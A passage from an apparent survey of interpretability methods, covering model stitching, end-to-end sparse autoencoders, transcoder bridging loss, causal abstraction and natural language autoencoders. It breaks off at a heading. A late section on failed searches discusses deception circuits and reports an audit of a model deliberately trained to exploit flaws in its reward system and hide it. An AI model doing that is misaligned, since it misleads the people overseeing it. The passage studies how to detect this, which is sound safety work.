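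The percentages don't measure how large the mistakes were. Many pairs of layers reached nearly the same accuracy, so a small difference could determine which ranked first. But some of these near-ties were between layers at opposite ends of the network, which do quite different work. *Model Stitching*, a 2022 workshop paper, had already reported unexpectedly high accuracies from stitching small ResNets. Direct matching is imperfect too, and barely beat guessing between different transformers, although every other measure Balogh and Jelasity tried also did poorly there.

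### Activations that no image produces

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task loss matching was creating out-of-distribution activations, meaning activations unlike any that the receiving network produces from real images. To test this they trained a separate detector for each layer. The detector is a classifier that takes the layer's activations as its input, and its energy for an activation a is

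$$E(a) = -\log\sum_c e^{z_c(a)}$$

where z_c is its score for class c. Energy is low when at least one class gets a high score. They then trained the detector further, so that activations from images like those in CIFAR-10 had low energy and activations from a collection of 300,000 assorted images had high energy.

Finally, they gave the detector the stitched activations and calculated how often a stitched activation had higher energy than a real one. This value is 0.5 if the detector can't tell the two apart and 1 if it separates them completely. For task loss matching, the values were mostly close to 1, even though the stitched networks were usually about as accurate as the originals. Some layers received abnormal activations even when joined to themselves. With direct matching, accuracy was high where the activations looked normal and low where they didn't.

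An affine map could manage this because the later layers of a classifier tend to gather images of the same class into clusters. T can send each cluster to any place that the receiving layers label correctly, even if no real image produces an activation there. With ten classes, T needs only ten such places.

The detector shows that abnormal activations accompany the misleading scores but doesn't prove that they cause them. Direct matching is a useful comparison, though, because it uses the same kind of map on the same layers and mostly avoids both problems. Balogh and Jelasity also repeated the test on a ResNet whose layers all had the same image resolution, which ruled out differences in resolution as the cause.

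They tested only image classifiers. A language model assigns a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens, and matching all of those probabilities is a much tighter constraint than getting one label right. Matching them nearly determines the activation at the last layer, but the activations in the layers between the substitute and the output can still differ.

Task loss matching is still useful when it fails. If training on the task itself can't find a map that lets the receiving network perform well, the source layer probably lacks the information in a form the receiver can use.

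### Stitching since 2025

Later work makes high stitching accuracy look like even weaker evidence. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together classifiers with very different biases. They also stitched models trained on other tasks and other kinds of data into image classifiers, and even succeeded when they replaced the first network with clustered random noise. If each cluster of noise stands for one class, this again works because T only has to map each cluster to activations that the receiver labels correctly.

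*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares two training objectives for stitching large general-purpose image models such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2. One matches activations at the join, and the other matches features at the end of the network. Matching the final features gave better accuracy in every configuration. With DINOv2 in front and SigLIP2 behind, the stitched model was more accurate than either original model, so it can't be a close imitation of either.

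Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that direct matching can also be misleading. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images, each with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. The network relied on the pixel so heavily that it did little better than chance on ordinary images. They then stitched it into a normal classifier, using images with the pixels added. In the deeper layers, the two networks scored as highly similar under every objective, including direct matching and one that matches the receiver's activations at the join and at every later layer except the output.

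Direct matching fails here because the pixel and the object always appear together. If every cat picture has a green pixel, a map from "green pixel" to "cat" will reproduce the normal classifier's activations quite well, even though that classifier detects the cat and the other network detects the pixel.

The remedy is to train T on images in which the two cues no longer go together. Athanasiadis and colleagues start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activation is almost the same as it was for a real photograph. If the second network relies on other cues, its response to the noise will differ from its response to the photograph, and a map trained to reproduce the response to the noise will do badly on normal images. With this change, the measured similarity between the pixel network and the normal classifier dropped to chance, while a network stitched to itself still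 scored well. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of the true similarity, so they judged each method by whether its results made sense in cases where the answer seemed obvious.

(Stitching has also reached interpretability directly. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses it to carry SAEs from one language model to another. A map that delivered the right information in an abnormal form would be of little use for this, because the SAE's features might not respond to it.)

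### SAEs trained end to end

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They argue that a feature's effect on reconstruction error may be a poor indicator of its effect on the model's predictions, so an ordinary SAE can waste features on details that don't affect those predictions.

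An end-to-end SAE is trained directly on the substitution test, with the model's weights frozen. Its loss is the KL divergence between the original model's output probabilities and those produced with the SAE substituted in, plus the usual sparsity penalty. The loss has no term for how closely the SAE reproduces the activation.

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with 46,080 features on GPT-2 small, using about 400 million tokens. End-to-end SAEs in the middle of the model raised the prediction loss less than 45 per cent as much as ordinary SAEs with the same number of active features. With about 40 active features per token, for example, the loss rose by 0.099 with end-to-end SAEs and by 0.228 with ordinary ones. Giving the ordinary SAEs more features or twice as much data did not noticeably narrow the gap.

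Braun and colleagues picked three SAEs with similar increases in loss to see what they did inside the model. The third kind adds a penalty on later layers. The last column gives the average length of the SAE's output relative to the real activation, excluding the first token of each passage.

| What the SAE learns to match | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss | Relative length |
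|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| The model's output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The SAE trained only on the model's output loss needs far fewer features than the ordinary SAE to reach the same loss, but the vector it produces is less than a third as long as the real activation. The model still predicts well because each layer rescales the residual stream before using it. However, the layer adds its result to the unscaled stream, which is now much too short, so the result has about three times its normal weight relative to what was already in the stream. Later layers therefore receive an unusual mixture of the two.

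Braun and colleagues measured this by comparing the activations at every later layer with those of the original model. The SAE trained only on the output did much worse than the ordinary SAE, despite having the same loss. Correcting for length reduced the difference considerably but did not remove it. The features also varied widely between random seeds, whereas ordinary SAEs found similar features each time. Apparently, many sets of features can lead the model to the same output through different computations. Lee and Heimersheim had warned of this explanation for the low KL divergence of end-to-end SAEs.

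### A penalty on later layers

Braun and colleagues anticipated the problem, and their third kind of SAE is meant to limit it. With the SAE at layer ℓ of a model with L layers, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL} + \varphi\|f\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1}\big\|\hat a^{k}-a^{k}\big\|_2^2$$

where a^k is the original model's activation at layer k, â^k is the activation with the SAE in place, and φ and β set the strength of the two penalties. The last term makes it costly to reach the right output through different later activations.

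The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so the SAE may still leave out anything that later layers don't use. Braun and colleagues found an example at layer 10. The first token of a passage has a huge activation in one particular direction, and other tokens also vary along that direction. The ordinary SAE reproduced this variation accurately and had a cluster of 593 features that pointed partly away from the direction. The SAE with the later-layer penalty had only two features in that cluster, and it reproduced the direction almost perfectly for the first token but poorly for the others. When Braun and colleagues replaced this part of the activation with values from other texts at every position except the first, the KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any of the next 29 directions they tested. The ordinary SAE had therefore been using features to represent variation that the model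 hardly used.

With the penalty, the SAE's activation errors in later layers became almost the same as the ordinary SAE's, and its features became consistent between seeds. It still needed only about half as many active features for a similar loss. In automated tests, its features scored at least as high for interpretability as the ordinary SAE's.

The penalty measures squared distance, though, so it has the same weakness that Braun and colleagues criticise in ordinary SAEs. They acknowledge that the penalty may encourage some features that matter less to the output.

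Another problem is that the training target is also the test score. Braun and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that a better explanation should account for more of the model's performance anyway. This is a reasonable argument for optimising KL divergence, but a low KL divergence is then weaker evidence that the SAE has found the model's own features, because training could have lowered it without finding them. The comparison of later activations was so informative for the SAE trained only on the output because its training had not targeted those activations.

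In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues still train SAEs to reconstruct the activation, but use gradients when choosing which features to keep active. The gradients estimate how strongly a small change would affect the model's output. This is meant to keep features that are weak in the activation but have a large effect on the output.

### A short fine-tune at the end

End-to-end training is expensive because every step has to run the rest of the model forwards and backwards. For Braun and colleagues it took between 2 and 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, showed that most of this is unnecessary. An SAE can train in the usual way and then switch to a mixed loss for the last 25 million tokens:

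$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\Big(\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\Big), \qquad \alpha=\frac{\|x-\hat x\|_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

α is recalculated for every batch so that the two terms always have the same size, and it is treated as a constant within each batch. This brief final stage removed 20 to 50 per cent of the increase in loss that the SAE caused. On Gemma 2 2B it usually matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same amount of data, but it did worse with only 20 active features per token.

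Such a quick improvement suggests that ordinary SAEs have a simple fault. Karvonen found that a very small (rank-2) correction to the SAE's weight matrices achieved more than half of the gain. Other methods, such as adding a small network after the SAE, also achieved more than half, but combining them with the fine-tune brought little further benefit, so they were probably all fixing the same fault. A sizeable part of the usual loss score may therefore depend on an error that has little to do with which features the SAE has found.

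Karvonen also fine-tuned with KL divergence alone. The loss was almost identical to that from the mixed objective, but the reconstruction error was much worse. A researcher who looked only at the model's predictions could not have told which SAE had drifted from the real activations.

The effect on the features is harder to judge. On SAEBench, fine-tuning improved some scores and lowered others, depending on the SAE's design. SAEs trained end to end from the start did clearly worse on several measures, including causal editing, even though their loss was similar. Karvonen takes this as a hint that they may have learned fundamentally different features. These results seem at odds with the good interpretability scores Braun and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different models and different tests, and a feature can be easy to describe without being useful for editing.

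Training on the output requires whole passages in order, whereas ordinary SAEs train on shuffled activations, and Karvonen suspects that the lack of shuffling also contributes to the worse results. Using 32 passages in each batch instead of 2 made little difference, but that test covered only the fine-tune. Some of the scores may also be unreliable, since Chanin found that one of the affected tests can rank a perfect set of features below imperfect ones. Karvonen also suggests that end-to-end features may be closer to what the model computes with but harder for people to interpret.

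### The bridging loss

When every layer has a substitute, the substitutes can also produce the right output by making errors that cancel out. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained a set of transcoders with a loss designed to prevent this.

They wanted to know what changes inside a language model when further training turns it into a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. They kept the reasoning model's attention layers but replaced each of its MLP layers with the corresponding layer from the original base model, plus a transcoder. The transcoder only has to supply the difference between the two versions of the MLP. In the smaller of their two model pairs, which had 7 billion parameters and 28 layers, each transcoder had 8,192 features.

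Their training objective combines three ways of measuring faithfulness. The first is the KL divergence between the reasoning model's output and that of the replacement model, with all the transcoders in place. The second is the squared error in the activations after each layer, divided by the squared length of the real activation. The third is the bridging loss, which runs part of one model and then switches to the other:

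$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bridge}} = \sum_{\ell}\mathrm{KL}\big(y,\ M_{>\ell}(\hat h_\ell)\big)+\sum_{\ell}\mathrm{KL}\big(y,\ \hat M_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here y is the reasoning model's normal output, h_ℓ is its activation after layer ℓ, and M_{>ℓ} is its remaining layers. Hats mark the same quantities in the replacement model. In the first sum, the original layers take the replacement model's activations as input, and in the second, the replacement layers take the original model's activations.

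Choosing between the two versions of each layer gives 2²⁸, or about 268 million, combinations, which is too many to train on. The bridging loss covers only combinations with a single switch between versions, and to save time Hu and colleagues pick one switching point at random for each training step. Even so, the KL and bridging losses together roughly triple the compute needed for training.

They then tested the transcoders by replacing only some of the reasoning model's layers, at the beginning, at the end, or one at a time. The fewer layers they replaced, the smaller the KL divergence, and it was always lower than when they replaced every layer. If later transcoders had been correcting the errors of earlier ones, replacing only some layers could have done more harm than replacing them all.

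Hu and colleagues also trained a version without the bridging loss. Its activation error remained very low, but the KL divergence rose when they swapped layers between the two models. The increase was largest when the replacement layers came at the end of the network.

A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose the first transcoder adds a small error e to the residual stream, and the second learns to subtract it. The replacement model's output then matches the original model's exactly. But if the original second layer replaces the second transcoder, nothing removes e, and if the original first layer replaces the first transcoder, the second transcoder subtracts an error that isn't there. If e is 5 per cent as long as the activation, the relative squared error is only 0.25 per cent, but the output can still change a lot if later layers are sensitive to e's direction.

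The experiment doesn't establish that the transcoders were cancelling each other's errors in this way. Without the bridging loss, each transcoder also trains only on activations that earlier transcoders have altered, so the original model's activations differ slightly from its training data. This would explain why the final layers were affected most. Either way, the transcoders had partly adapted to one another instead of each imitating its own layer, and the activation error barely reflected this.

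Braun and colleagues' SAE trained only on the output had the opposite fault. Its KL divergence was low, but its activations in later layers were far from the original model's. Low activation error can hide a small mistake that strongly affects the output, and low output loss can hide a large change in activations that happens to have little effect on it. Both measures are therefore worth reporting, even when training used just one.

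The low activation error is also less impressive than it would be for an ordinary transcoder, because the base model's MLP layers perform most of the computation. Without transcoders, the mixed model and the reasoning model had the same most likely token 71.5 per cent of the time. Adding transcoders with about ten active features per token raised this to 90.8 per cent.

The bridging loss also compares the two models only at the boundaries between layers. A transcoder could do well on every exchange and still compute its output from different input features than the layer uses, as long as the two sets of features occur together in the training text. A penalty on differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's would constrain this more directly, because it compares how their outputs change in response to small changes in the input.

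## Why a perfect substitute need not share the mechanism

A substitute that reproduced its target's outputs without error might still compute them differently, as the two sorting algorithms do. The usual test is to change the inner steps of both systems and compare the effects. To do this, researchers have to decide which part of one system corresponds to which part of the other. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this choice is unrestricted, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the same task.

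### Matching a network to an algorithm

Their theorem concerns causal abstraction, a formal account of when a network carries out an algorithm. The algorithm is a set of variables, each depending on earlier ones. The network carries it out if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change inside the network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe two small circuits. Both take two pairs of objects as input and output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The stepwise circuit checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and compares the results. The direct circuit also checks the left pair but never uses the result. Instead, it computes the answer from all four objects in a single step.

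The table shows what happens when the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't.

| | Normal answer | Answer after changing the left-pair result to "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise circuit | no | yes |
| Direct circuit | no | no |
| Direct circuit, described in other variables | no | yes |

The first two rows show that the circuits work differently, but describing the direct circuit with different variables can hide this. The direct circuit has no variable for the right pair, but a researcher can calculate one from the two it does have, because the right pair has the same result as the left if the answer is "yes" and the opposite result if it is "no". The researcher can then describe the circuit's state by "left" and "right" instead of "left" and "answer" without losing information. In the new description, changing "left" while keeping "right" fixed also changes the stored answer,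 so the output becomes "yes", as in the stepwise circuit.

For a layer of a neural network, an alignment map φ plays the part of the new description. It is an invertible function that turns the activation h into a new list of numbers, and the researcher assigns some of these numbers to each variable in the algorithm. To test the match, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and moves the numbers for one variable v from the source to the base:

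$$h' = \phi^{-1}\Big(\big[\phi(h_{\text{source}})\big]_{v},\ \big[\phi(h_{\text{base}})\big]_{\text{rest}}\Big)$$

The rest of the network then runs on h′. This is an interchange intervention. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm, and interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Researchers usually train φ to maximize this accuracy, and until recently they mostly restricted φ to linear functions such as rotations.

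### The theorem and its proof

Sutter and colleagues drop the restriction to linear maps. They prove that, for any algorithm, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the right answer, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it;
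- the network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, and still have one spare neuron in each layer;
- the network performs the task correctly.

Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second if its arithmetic is exact. The third can fail in principle, because some language models might be unable to rank certain tokens first, but this seems rare in practice.

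The proof amounts to building a lookup table. Suppose, for example, that a layer has two neurons, the algorithm has one variable, and four inputs produce the activations h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. Let φ send h₁ to (1, 1), h₂ to (2, 2), and so on. Either number alone now identifies the input, so the first number determines the variable's correct value.

When input 1 is the base and input 3 is the source, the swap gives (3, 1). No input produces this pair, so the researcher is still free to choose which activation φ⁻¹ assigns to it. The algorithm determines the correct answer after this swap, and some activation makes the network give that answer. The researcher assigns that activation to (3, 1) and does the same for the other eleven mixed pairs. The network then gives the correct answer for all sixteen combinations of base and source.

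The same construction works with infinitely many inputs. The mixed activations are countable, but uncountably many activations lead to each output, so unused ones are always available. Sutter and colleagues build the map this way one layer at a time, then extend it to the activations that the test never uses.

In the four-input case, the network itself supplies the answer only when the base and the source are the same. The other twelve answers come from the table, which the researcher filled in from the algorithm. The perfect score therefore shows very little about how the network works.

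The theorem implies that finding *some* translation that matches the substitute's steps to the model's is no evidence that they compute in the same way, unless there are limits on the translation. It doesn't imply that a transcoder can match any MLP layer, because a transcoder's features read the activation through one linear map and a threshold and write in fixed directions, which leaves far less freedom than an arbitrary φ.

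### Perfect scores in untrained models

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest left the neurons unchanged, others were linear, and the most complex were reversible neural networks with several layers.

They first used the task with two pairs of objects, known as hierarchical equality. Each object was a list of four numbers, and a small three-layer network had learned the task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks both pairs matched the network much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network keeps the two results. With non-linear maps, the match was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex maps reached a match of over 80 per cent in an untrained network with random weights.

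The results were more extreme for language models. In indirect object identification, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and breaks off just before naming the person to whom Kristi gave something. The model should continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters for an algorithm whose single variable records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two largest models had learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size. In the two smallest models, the maps were less accurate after training than before.

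This is possible even though an untrained model can't do the task. When the researcher swaps nothing, φ⁻¹ undoes φ, and the model gives the same wrong answers it would give without the map. The perfect score must therefore come from runs with a swap, where the trained map determines which activation the later layers receive. The alignment map supplies an ability that the model lacks, much as a trained stitching map could make an image classifier work on clustered noise. The model only has to preserve the information in its input, which random weights generally do.

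The maps had two limits. On hierarchical equality, none of them matched the network to an algorithm that copies the first object and computes everything else from the copy. Their accuracy stayed around 50 per cent, about what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the maps were too small, since the activations contained the first object. Maps for the language models did well on new texts with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when the names in the test had not appeared in the maps' training data.

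Training made the algorithm easier to find. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect before training and throughout it, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. The complexity of the map needed for a match therefore seems to be informative about the model, even when the best achievable accuracy is not.

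### Restricting the map

Allowing only linear maps is one way to make the test informative again. Like the affine maps used in stitching, a linear map adds little computation. Each layer of a network also begins with linear operations, so the next layer can easily use information that a linear map can isolate. The results on the 410-million-parameter model fit this view.

However, allowing only linear maps assumes something about how networks encode information, which is what researchers want to find out. Some small recurrent networks store a sequence of symbols in a way that no linear map can separate, with each symbol's position encoded in the size of a vector. Large language models may be different, since Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained one had encoded a variable of this sort non-linearly. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy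 on the task, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

Researchers could also allow any map but report its complexity alongside its accuracy. An algorithm that needs only a one-layer map would then count as better supported than one that needs eight layers. But researchers have no agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy. They had the same argument about the classifiers used in probing. They proposed several ways to discount a powerful probe's success but, as Sutter and colleagues point out, never settled the argument.

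Geiger, who helped develop causal abstraction for neural networks, gives a different reply with Harding and Icard. They accept the theorem and are willing to conclude that a network implements every algorithm that some alignment map matches to it. They think this minimal sense of "implements" is still useful because the map lets a researcher control the network, by specifying how to change the activation to get any effect the algorithm predicts. They see the theorem as a stronger version of an old philosophical puzzle from Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects carry out any computation one likes.

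Geiger and colleagues deny that every such match explains the network well. People usually want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after further training, as well as explain the behaviour they have already recorded. If a child solves the pairs task for shapes and faces with the stepwise algorithm, the child should also manage shapes and arrows after learning to tell up from down. A lookup table has no entry for arrows, so it can't predict what the child will do with them.

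Some evidence suggests that less contrived matches do better. Geiger and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, for example when a price appeared in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The failure on new names also supports their position, and Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should be central to such tests.

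I think this is the more useful reply, since a researcher can check it without first settling how networks encode information.

 The cost is that a perfect match no longer counts for much on the inputs where the researcher found it.

### Many perfect SAEs

SAEs already meet the requirement that maps be simple, because they rebuild an activation as a sum of fixed directions. But a perfect score doesn't determine their features either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves this for the simplest possible case, in which every activation has the form x = av, where the direction v is fixed and only the number a varies.

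One feature that writes in the direction v can rebuild these activations exactly. So can two features that point partly away from v in opposite ways. Let u be any direction at right angles to v, and θ any angle between 0 and 90 degrees:

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u, \qquad \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,\big(d_+ + d_-\big) = a\,v$$

The parts along u cancel and the parts along v add up to the activation. At 60 degrees, for example, the features are 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u, and each is active with strength a. (If a can be negative, the SAE needs two more features that point the opposite way.)

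Each choice of u and θ gives a different SAE with zero error, so there are infinitely many. Two of them can also have nearly orthogonal features. If a second SAE uses the same θ but a direction u′ at right angles to both u and v, the cosine similarity between its features and those of the first SAE has magnitude cos²θ, which is 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0.03 at 80 degrees. All of these SAEs would get a perfect score in a substitution test because they reproduce the original activation exactly.

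The choice matters when someone removes a feature to see what it does. At 80 degrees, removing both features leaves a squared error of a², but removing only one leaves about 8.3a². Nearly all of this larger error lies along u, where the original activation had no component. The removed feature looks extremely important, but most of the error arises because it no longer cancels the other feature along u, and that cancellation exists only inside the SAE.

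Something similar happens in real models. In the middle layers of the paper's ten models, a few tokens with massive activations caused between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variation in activations to lie along one direction. The paper ranks SAE features by how much the loss rises without them, and counts a feature as matched if an SAE trained from another random seed has a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In five models, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features had no match on average, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature at right angles to the dominant direction caused 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole feature. One would expect this if the damage came from broken cancellations.

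The example depends on the SAE limiting how many features can be active but not how strongly they activate. A penalty on total strength would favour the single feature, because its total strength is |a|, while that of the two-feature solution is |a|/cos θ, which is always greater. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that recurred between seeds from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. The number of active features and the reconstruction error each changed by less than 1 per cent, so the usual scores would barely have shown the difference.

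However, the penalty didn't produce the tidy solution in the example. The number of features partly aligned with the dominant direction rose from 65 to about 1,300, and these features still made up 73 per cent of the top 50. They had become consistent between seeds without merging into one feature. This consistency is also limited evidence that the model computes with those features, because the penalty selects the solution with the smallest total strength whether or not the model uses them.

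Alternatives are unusually easy to find when a signal lies along a single direction, and activations that contain many independently varying concepts may allow far fewer. But the single-direction case violates the condition in Ghosh and colleagues' convergence proof that all the best solutions share one set of features. Training an SAE on more data would not single out one solution when several have zero error.

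### Descriptions that identify without explaining

Natural language autoencoders use English text in place of sparse features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and Šekrst and Geld describe how it works.

The method trains two copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word's vector and writes a description of four or five short fragments. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads the description, and a learned affine map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ of h. Both copies train to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by regression. Because the error can't be backpropagated through a choice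 of words, the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a more accurate reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The text is readable because, before the main training, both copies are trained on summaries that Anthropic's Claude wrote of the passage leading up to each activation. During the main training, a penalty then keeps the verbalizer's choice of words close to what it learned from those summaries.

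For three Claude models, the explained variance was about 0.6 to 0.8 at one layer roughly two-thirds of the way through each model, which is a lot of information to pass through a few phrases. Even a score of 1 would not show that the descriptions explain anything, because the verbalizer could quote the model's input and the reconstructor, as a copy of the model's early layers, could recompute the activation from the quotation. According to Šekrst and Geld, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but had not seen it happen.

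Šekrst and Geld give the example of a two-part description of an activation. The first part lists the apologetic words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and the second claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, the second could be missing or false without affecting the score. If it claimed instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would fall only to the extent that those words moved the reconstruction away from the original. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a claim about what the activation does is true.

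The best reply comes from interventions by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. When a model was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description included the model's plan to end with "rabbit". They changed this to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another test, they edited a description so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, and the model's answers changed too.

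Šekrst and Geld respond that editing the word makes the reconstructor produce a different activation, which naturally affects the model. The result shows that the activation influences the answer, but not that the activation is a belief about rewards. It might equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the same edit would shift any of these in the same direction.

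This objection is stronger for the reward case than for the rhyme. "The model intends to end with rabbit" makes a definite prediction about what changing the activation will do, and that prediction came true in about half of the attempts, although training had never rewarded it. This is evidence for the claim about planning, but it came from the intervention and supports only the part of the description that the researchers edited.

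In a more direct test of the descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims about the input text and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more harm than removing false ones, so the score favours truth to some extent. But removing false claims close to the subject did more harm than removing unrelated ones, as Šekrst and Geld would expect if the reconstructor rewards closeness. Both trends were noisy, and the rate of invented details did not fall during training. The experiment tested only claims about the text, which a reader can check anyway, and not claims about the model's reasoning, which readers most need to trust.

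### When a search finds nothing

A researcher who finds a mechanism in a substitute can test it by intervening on the original model, as in the rhyme experiment. If the search finds nothing, there is no candidate to test. Barez and colleagues raise this problem for AI safety. Researchers who find no deception circuit in a substitute can report only that the substitute doesn't appear to contain one. The original model may produce the same outputs through different steps, and those steps may include deception.

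Good substitution scores don't show that a mechanism missing from the substitute is also missing from the model. Mao and colleagues found no circuit for writing or reading memories in transcoders that agreed with the model on almost every prompt, but the transcoders could have reached the same outputs without a circuit that the model has. Natural language autoencoders have the further problem that each one covers a single layer. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might still treat the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence.

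A failed search can still be weak evidence, and how weak depends on how often the search would succeed if the mechanism were there. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has the mechanism, and r the chance that the search finds it if so. If the search never raises a false alarm, then after finding nothing

$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{not found}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)}$$

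If a search's target has a 50 per cent chance of being present, and the search detects 90 per cent of such targets, finding nothing lowers that chance to 9 per cent. A search that detects only 30 per cent lowers it to 41 per cent. Explained variance and output agreement don't measure how reliable the search is.

Researchers can estimate r by planting a known mechanism in a model and searching for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something close to this with a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal that it did so. An automated auditor using a natural language autoencoder found the cause without seeing the training data. But a success rate for planted mechanisms may not hold for those that arise in ordinary training, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

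Barez and colleagues suggest two ways to make substitutes more trustworthy. Researchers could train them with interchange interventions, treating each feature as a variable in an algorithm that the model should match. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that this would need a restricted alignment map. Theorists could also look for an upper limit on how much a substitute's computation can differ from the model's at a given reconstruction error. Reconstruction error alone can't provide such a limit for SAE features, because in the single-direction example the features can be almost completely different even though the error is zero.

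## Toy models whose mechanism is known

Nobody has a list of the features a real language model uses, so researchers have to judge a substitute by indirect signs, such as its loss or how readable its features are. In a toy model, they choose the features themselves, so they can compare the substitute's features with the true ones and check whether the usual scores would have revealed a mismatch. Artificial activations made from known features are enough to test an SAE, which only describes what an activation contains. To test a transcoder, researchers need a small network whose computation they know.

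### Recovering features from artificial activations

Besides building random controls, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

where f_i is the direction of feature i, b_i is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and c_i is a strength that is usually close to 1. About 20 features were active at a time. Each SAE also had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so a poor result couldn't be blamed on mismatched settings.

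They compared four designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. TopK keeps the 20 strongest features for every activation, while BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a whole batch, so some activations get more than 20 and others fewer. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

When all the true features were active equally often, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three SAE designs had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any SAE feature. When some features were much more frequent than others, as seems to happen in real models, all four designs had an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered between 7 and 9 per cent.

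The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. Frequencies ranged from about once in 16 activations to once in 316,000. With that spread, the most frequent 7 per cent of features account for half of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43 per cent for almost 99 per cent. TopK may therefore have missed over half the features but only about 1 per cent of the activity. That would hardly matter for a rough summary of typical activations, but it would matter a lot to someone looking for a mechanism that the model rarely uses.

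The features that the other three designs recovered account for only 50 to 60 per cent of the activity, yet these designs explained 71 per cent of the variation. They must have reproduced some of the remaining activity without recovering the features that produced it.

This is possible because the space is crowded. If 20 features are active at strength 1, an inactive feature's direction typically has a dot product of about 0.45 with the activation through chance overlaps. For about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features, the dot product is above 1, which is what an active feature would give on its own. An SAE selects active features largely by dot products like these, so it could select many wrong combinations that fit fairly well.

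TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs failed because of their constraints or training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also think its advantage is an artefact of the simple data, because on Gemma 2 2B the gap in scores between a fully trained SAE and one with random parts was about the same for TopK as for other designs. This is weak evidence, since their main argument is that those scores can't be used to determine whether an SAE has found the true features.

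### Too few active features

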